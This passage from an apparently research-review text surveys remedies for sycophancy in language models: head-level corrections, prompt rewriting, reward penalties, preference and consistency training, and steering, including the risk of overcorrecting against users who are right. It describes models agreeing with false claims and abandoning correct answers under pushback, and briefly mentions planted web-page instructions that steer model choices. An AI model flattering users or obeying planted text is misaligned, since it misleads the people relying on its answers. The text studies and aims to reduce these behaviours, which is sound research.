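Switching off even the right heads can impair useful behavior, since people constantly rely on a model's ability to take information from the prompt. A user may correct the spelling of a name, paste in a contract and ask about its notice period, or give three examples of a format to follow. Switching off the answer-selection heads that Sun and colleagues studied would also stop the model from changing its answer when new evidence justifies it.

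### Correcting where the answer-selection heads read

Sun and colleagues therefore left the copying intact and changed what directs it. They froze the model and added a small learned correction to the answer-selection heads' keys, the vectors that a head compares with the query from the final position:

key(j) = W_K · x(j) + B · (Aᵀ · x(j)),

where W_K is the original key matrix. Aᵀ reads two features from the vector x(j), and B turns them into an adjustment to the key. The correction applies only when the final position is choosing where to read. Training rewarded attention to the right option over the one that the passage argued for, and discouraged any change on neutral prompts.

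On questions held out from training, accuracy under persuasion rose by 12.3 to 41.3 points across the four models. The corrected models still correctly answered 95% to 96% of the neutral prompts they had originally answered correctly. Training the same kind of correction on random heads in the same layers did almost nothing, and reversing the sign of the learned correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. Both results are good evidence that the chosen heads' attention controls the answer.

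The team also trained corrections on two kinds of appeal and tested them on the third, for example training on logic and emotion and testing on credibility. Accuracy on the third kind rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points, so the correction is not specific to one style of rhetoric.

The correction may instead teach the model to avoid whatever the passage recommends. Every persuasive passage in training and testing argued for a wrong option, so this would score as well as teaching the model to prefer the true option. Testing on passages that argue for the right option would distinguish the two.

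The results on web pages add to this worry. A correction trained to resist planted instructions made models choose the manipulated page less often, by 29 to 47 points, but they kept only 68% to 82% of their original choices when no page contained an instruction.

The remedy doesn't favor either explanation. It confirms that a passage influences the model by shifting its attention, which is consistent with copying, approval-seeking and evidence-weighing.

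### Taking the opinion out of the prompt

A cruder approach is to edit the prompt and leave the model unchanged. In *System 2 Attention* (2023), Weston and Sukhbaatar had a Llama-2 model rewrite each prompt without opinions or irrelevant material, then answer the rewritten version. On trivia questions with a user's opinion added, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%. The later experiments by Dubois and colleagues edited prompts more mildly, turning a user's statements into questions while keeping their content.

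Removing the user's opinion is useful in practice but doesn't show why it mattered, because the removal leaves the model with neither an opinion to copy nor a stated view to side with. Partial edits would be more informative, such as deleting "I believe" but leaving the letter B, or keeping the user's endorsement but replacing the letter with a description.

The method also requires an extra pass through the model, and the model doing the editing has to read the opinion first. If it favors the user's view while rewriting, the bias remains but is harder to see. It may also delete evidence.

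### Changing the reward

On the approval-seeking account, developers should stop preference training from favouring agreement. The sixth theorem of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia gives the smallest change that achieves this. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim, where

λ = max( 0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀) ),

and m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the average exponentiated rewards of agreeing and correcting replies. In the earlier example, every agreeing reply earned 0.5 more reward and β was 4, so log(m₁/m₀) is 2 and λ is 0.5. The penalty cancels the advantage exactly, and the model still agrees with false claims 20% of the time after training instead of 65%. Among all the policies that avoid an increase, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

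The correction is designed to address only that 20%. It doesn't remove sycophancy a model had before preference training, including any that came from copying or from imitating other assistants. In the small open models examined in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, most of the sycophancy came before preference training, so even a perfect correction would have left it in place.

Because of this limitation, developers could use the correction as an experiment by training two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without. The difference between them would measure what the reward had added. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia have not run that experiment, and they describe their analysis of the correction as theoretical. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and found less sycophancy when they used the adjusted reward to choose the best of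 several replies.

The agreement score is hard to compute accurately in practice, because users often imply a view without stating it, and a reply can endorse that view through what it emphasises. A detector will make mistakes on such cases, and training against it will favour replies that agree in ways it misses. The penalty also applies only to false claims, so someone has to determine which claims are false.

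Developers could instead change the preference data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's conjecture about raters suggests having one person write the prompt and another rate the replies, but nobody has tested this. They also think their analysis supports replacing human raters with rules or AI systems. That looks doubtful for AI judges, given their stronger preference for sycophantic replies.

Preference training can also directly reduce agreement. Pandey used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one without training a separate reward model. Training on 1,000 pairs built from trivia questions reduced agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B-IT. The odds of agreement fell 19-fold in Mistral and 2.8-fold in Gemma.

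Training barely changed the models' internal signal that a claim is false. Pandey measured how well a probe trained on sycophancy prompts could detect false statements in general, and its score changed by less than 0.026 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As in the newer Llama model, training seems to have changed how the signal affects the answer rather than the signal itself. Pandey suggests that this kind of fix could be fragile, because other prompts might bring the sycophancy back. The tests used a single turn, so they don't show whether the trained models would give in to repeated pushback.

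Training on preference pairs that penalize agreement should reduce it under either explanation, so a reduction would not show where the agreement came from. To learn whether copying was involved, researchers could measure contextual entrainment before and after training. If agreement fell 19-fold while entrainment stayed the same, the training would have either added something that counteracts copying or weakened some other mechanism.

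### Training on supervised examples

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on claims taken from public language datasets. Each prompt included a user's opinion that was independent of whether the claim was true, so agreeing with the user did not help the model find the right answer. They kept only claims that the model could already judge correctly. The training reduced how often models matched users' opinions by up to about ten percentage points.

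This is consistent with both explanations. If the model is copying, it learns that the copied answer is unreliable. If it has learned to please users, it gets examples in which pleasing them is wrong half the time.

Consistency training needs no labelled answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took Gemini 2.5 Flash's own answer y₀ to a plain prompt x and trained the model to give it again when the prompt also contained a misleading cue. The training minimises

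−log π( y₀ | x with the cue ).

A second version instead made the model's internal activity on the two prompts similar. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally. Matching internal activity doesn't test whether a particular circuit is responsible, because it acts on everything the cue changes and so would suppress both copying and deference.

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* tested whether training has to update the implicated heads. The training conversations taught models to keep a correct answer when challenged, and to apologise for a wrong one and revise it. The researchers trained either the whole network or only the heads they had linked to apologies (64 in Llama-2-13B).

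| Llama-2-13B | Right answers kept after a challenge (%) | Accuracy on maths word problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| Whole network trained | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| 64 implicated heads trained | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads trained | 74.1 | Not given |
| Small add-on matrices trained | 79.7 | 37.9 |

Training the whole network harmed the model's other abilities more. Mistral-7B's accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 65.8% to 8.2%, whereas training only the chosen heads left it at 66.7%.

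The row for random heads matters most for the question of cause. Training 64 random heads achieved about four fifths of the improvement, though results varied more between runs. So a developer can largely fix the behaviour by training heads that had no special part in producing it. LoRA, a standard method that trains add-on matrices, also preserved maths ability without targeting particular heads. Preserving that ability may therefore depend more on keeping the change small than on where the change is made.

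Random heads failed in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, probably because their correction could adjust only a few heads' attention from one position. Training all the matrices of 64 heads gives a model far more room to learn a new rule.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* proposes intervening earlier, by curating the supervised data. Datasets built around personas tended to score high on its sycophancy direction. But the proposal is untested, and a filter based on that direction might remove cheerful replies rather than deferential ones. A fair test would train the same base model with and without the high-scoring datasets. If sycophancy fell without them, that would show the model had learned it by imitation. Approval could still be the original source, because commercial assistants wrote many of the replies and may themselves have become sycophantic through training on human approval.

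### Steering and plain instructions

Genadi and colleagues compared their steering of attention heads with a simple instruction to stay truthful and not agree blindly with the user.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up, no remedy (%) | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| With the instruction (%) | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| With random steering of heads (%) | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| With targeted steering of heads (%) | 34.4 | 25.0 |

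Steering did better than the instruction in both models. In Llama, however, steering in random directions produced about a third of the improvement, so part of the benefit may come from disturbing the heads in any way. The advantage also shrank on other questions. Steering lowered Gemma's rate by less than one point on the ARC science questions, and in Llama it beat the instruction on ARC (46.7% against 49.6%) but not on MMLU (58.8% against 58.3%).

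Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma using a general truthfulness direction from earlier research. Both its first and second answers became more accurate, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as before. Improving a model's factual accuracy is evidently not enough to make it keep its correct answers when challenged.

For open-ended replies, the best figures come from *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which steered three models on 20 prompts containing plausible but misguided beliefs. An AI judge scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Steering away from agreement lowered the average score by 6.2 points in SmolLM3, 11.0 in OLMo 3 and 5.2 in Tülu 3, with little effect on coherence. Only the drop in OLMo 3 was clearly larger than its margin of error. Steering towards agreement had a larger effect in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, raising their scores by 20 points or more.

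### Results by form of sycophancy

Researchers have usually tested each remedy on the form of sycophancy it was built for. A dash means the experiments described here give no result.

| Remedy | User proposes a wrong answer | User only pushes back | User states an opinion or asks for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking entrainment heads | – | – | – |
| Zeroing one opinion head | Right answer restored in up to 44% of selected cases | – | – |
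| Correcting answer-selection heads | Accuracy up 12 to 41 points | – | – |
| Removing the opinion from the prompt | Accuracy up 17.5 points | – | – |
| Preference training against agreement | Agreement down 46% and 93% | – | – |
| Synthetic data | – | – | Opinion matching down by up to about 10 points |
| Training 64 implicated heads | – | Right answers kept: 19% to 87% | Opinion matching: 83% to 81% |
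| Steering attention heads | – | Right answers given up: down 6 and 27 points | – |
| Steering the residual stream | – | Little change in Gemma | Judged sycophancy down 5 to 11 points |

The row for the 64 implicated heads is the clearest test of transfer. Training those heads nearly eliminated retreat under pushback, but Llama-2-13B still matched users' opinions on philosophy, politics and language research 81.3% of the time, down from 83.5%. Training the whole network on the same conversations reduced this to 80.7% at best, so the choice of heads wasn't the obstacle. The conversations were about right and wrong answers, and apparently taught the model little about matters of opinion. This agrees with the evidence that different forms of sycophancy have partly separate mechanisms. Developers therefore can't assume that training a model to defend its arithmetic will also make it question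 a user's account of a quarrel.

### Users who are right

A remedy overcorrects if it makes a model resist users who are right. Most of the results above can't show this because they include only cases in which the user is wrong, so a model that ignored everyone would score perfectly.

The figures from Genadi and colleagues allow a check. They challenged every answer, right or wrong, so

second accuracy = first accuracy × (1 − share of right answers given up) + share of all answers corrected.

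Unsteered Gemma got 52.4% of answers right at first and 42.6% after the challenge, and gave up 40.7% of its right answers. The wrong answers it corrected after the challenge were therefore 11.5% of all answers, or about 24% of those that were wrong at first. With steering, Gemma corrected about 39% of its wrong answers. In Llama, steering lowered the share of wrong answers corrected from about 25% to 22%. So steering made both models less likely to give up right answers without making them much less likely to correct wrong ones.

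The same calculation gives a less reassuring result for *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. Before training, Llama-2-13B corrected roughly 40% of its wrong answers after a challenge. After training on the implicated heads, it corrected about 13%, even though the training examples included wrong answers that the model revised. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over five datasets. The trained model was still more accurate overall after a challenge (47.6%, up from 30%), but it seems to have become firmer partly by becoming less responsive to challenges, even when its answer was wrong.

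Penalties on agreement carry a similar risk if the detector can't tell true claims from false ones. In the earlier example, where agreement earns 0.5 more reward and β is 4, a penalty of 1 reduces agreement with false claims from the initial 20% to about 3%. If the penalty also applies to true claims, and the model initially agreed with 80% of those, agreement with them falls to about 35%. Fein and colleagues encountered this trade-off when they edited reward models.

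Synthetic data and consistency training inherently risk making a model ignore informed users along with mistaken ones. When an opinion is independent of the truth, the best policy is to ignore it, and a model can learn this policy too well. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to its own answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user who is right 90% of the time gives the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the user's answer is now about 86% likely to be right, but a perfectly consistent model would keep its own answer.

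Training data could instead vary how reliable the user is. In some conversations, the prompt could describe the user as having the manual open, and the user would be right 90% of the time. In others, it could describe the user as guessing, and the user would be right half the time. A model would then lose reward by ignoring the user in the first kind of conversation or by always agreeing in the second. Evaluations would need to vary reliability in the same way and measure agreement separately for users who are right and users who are wrong.
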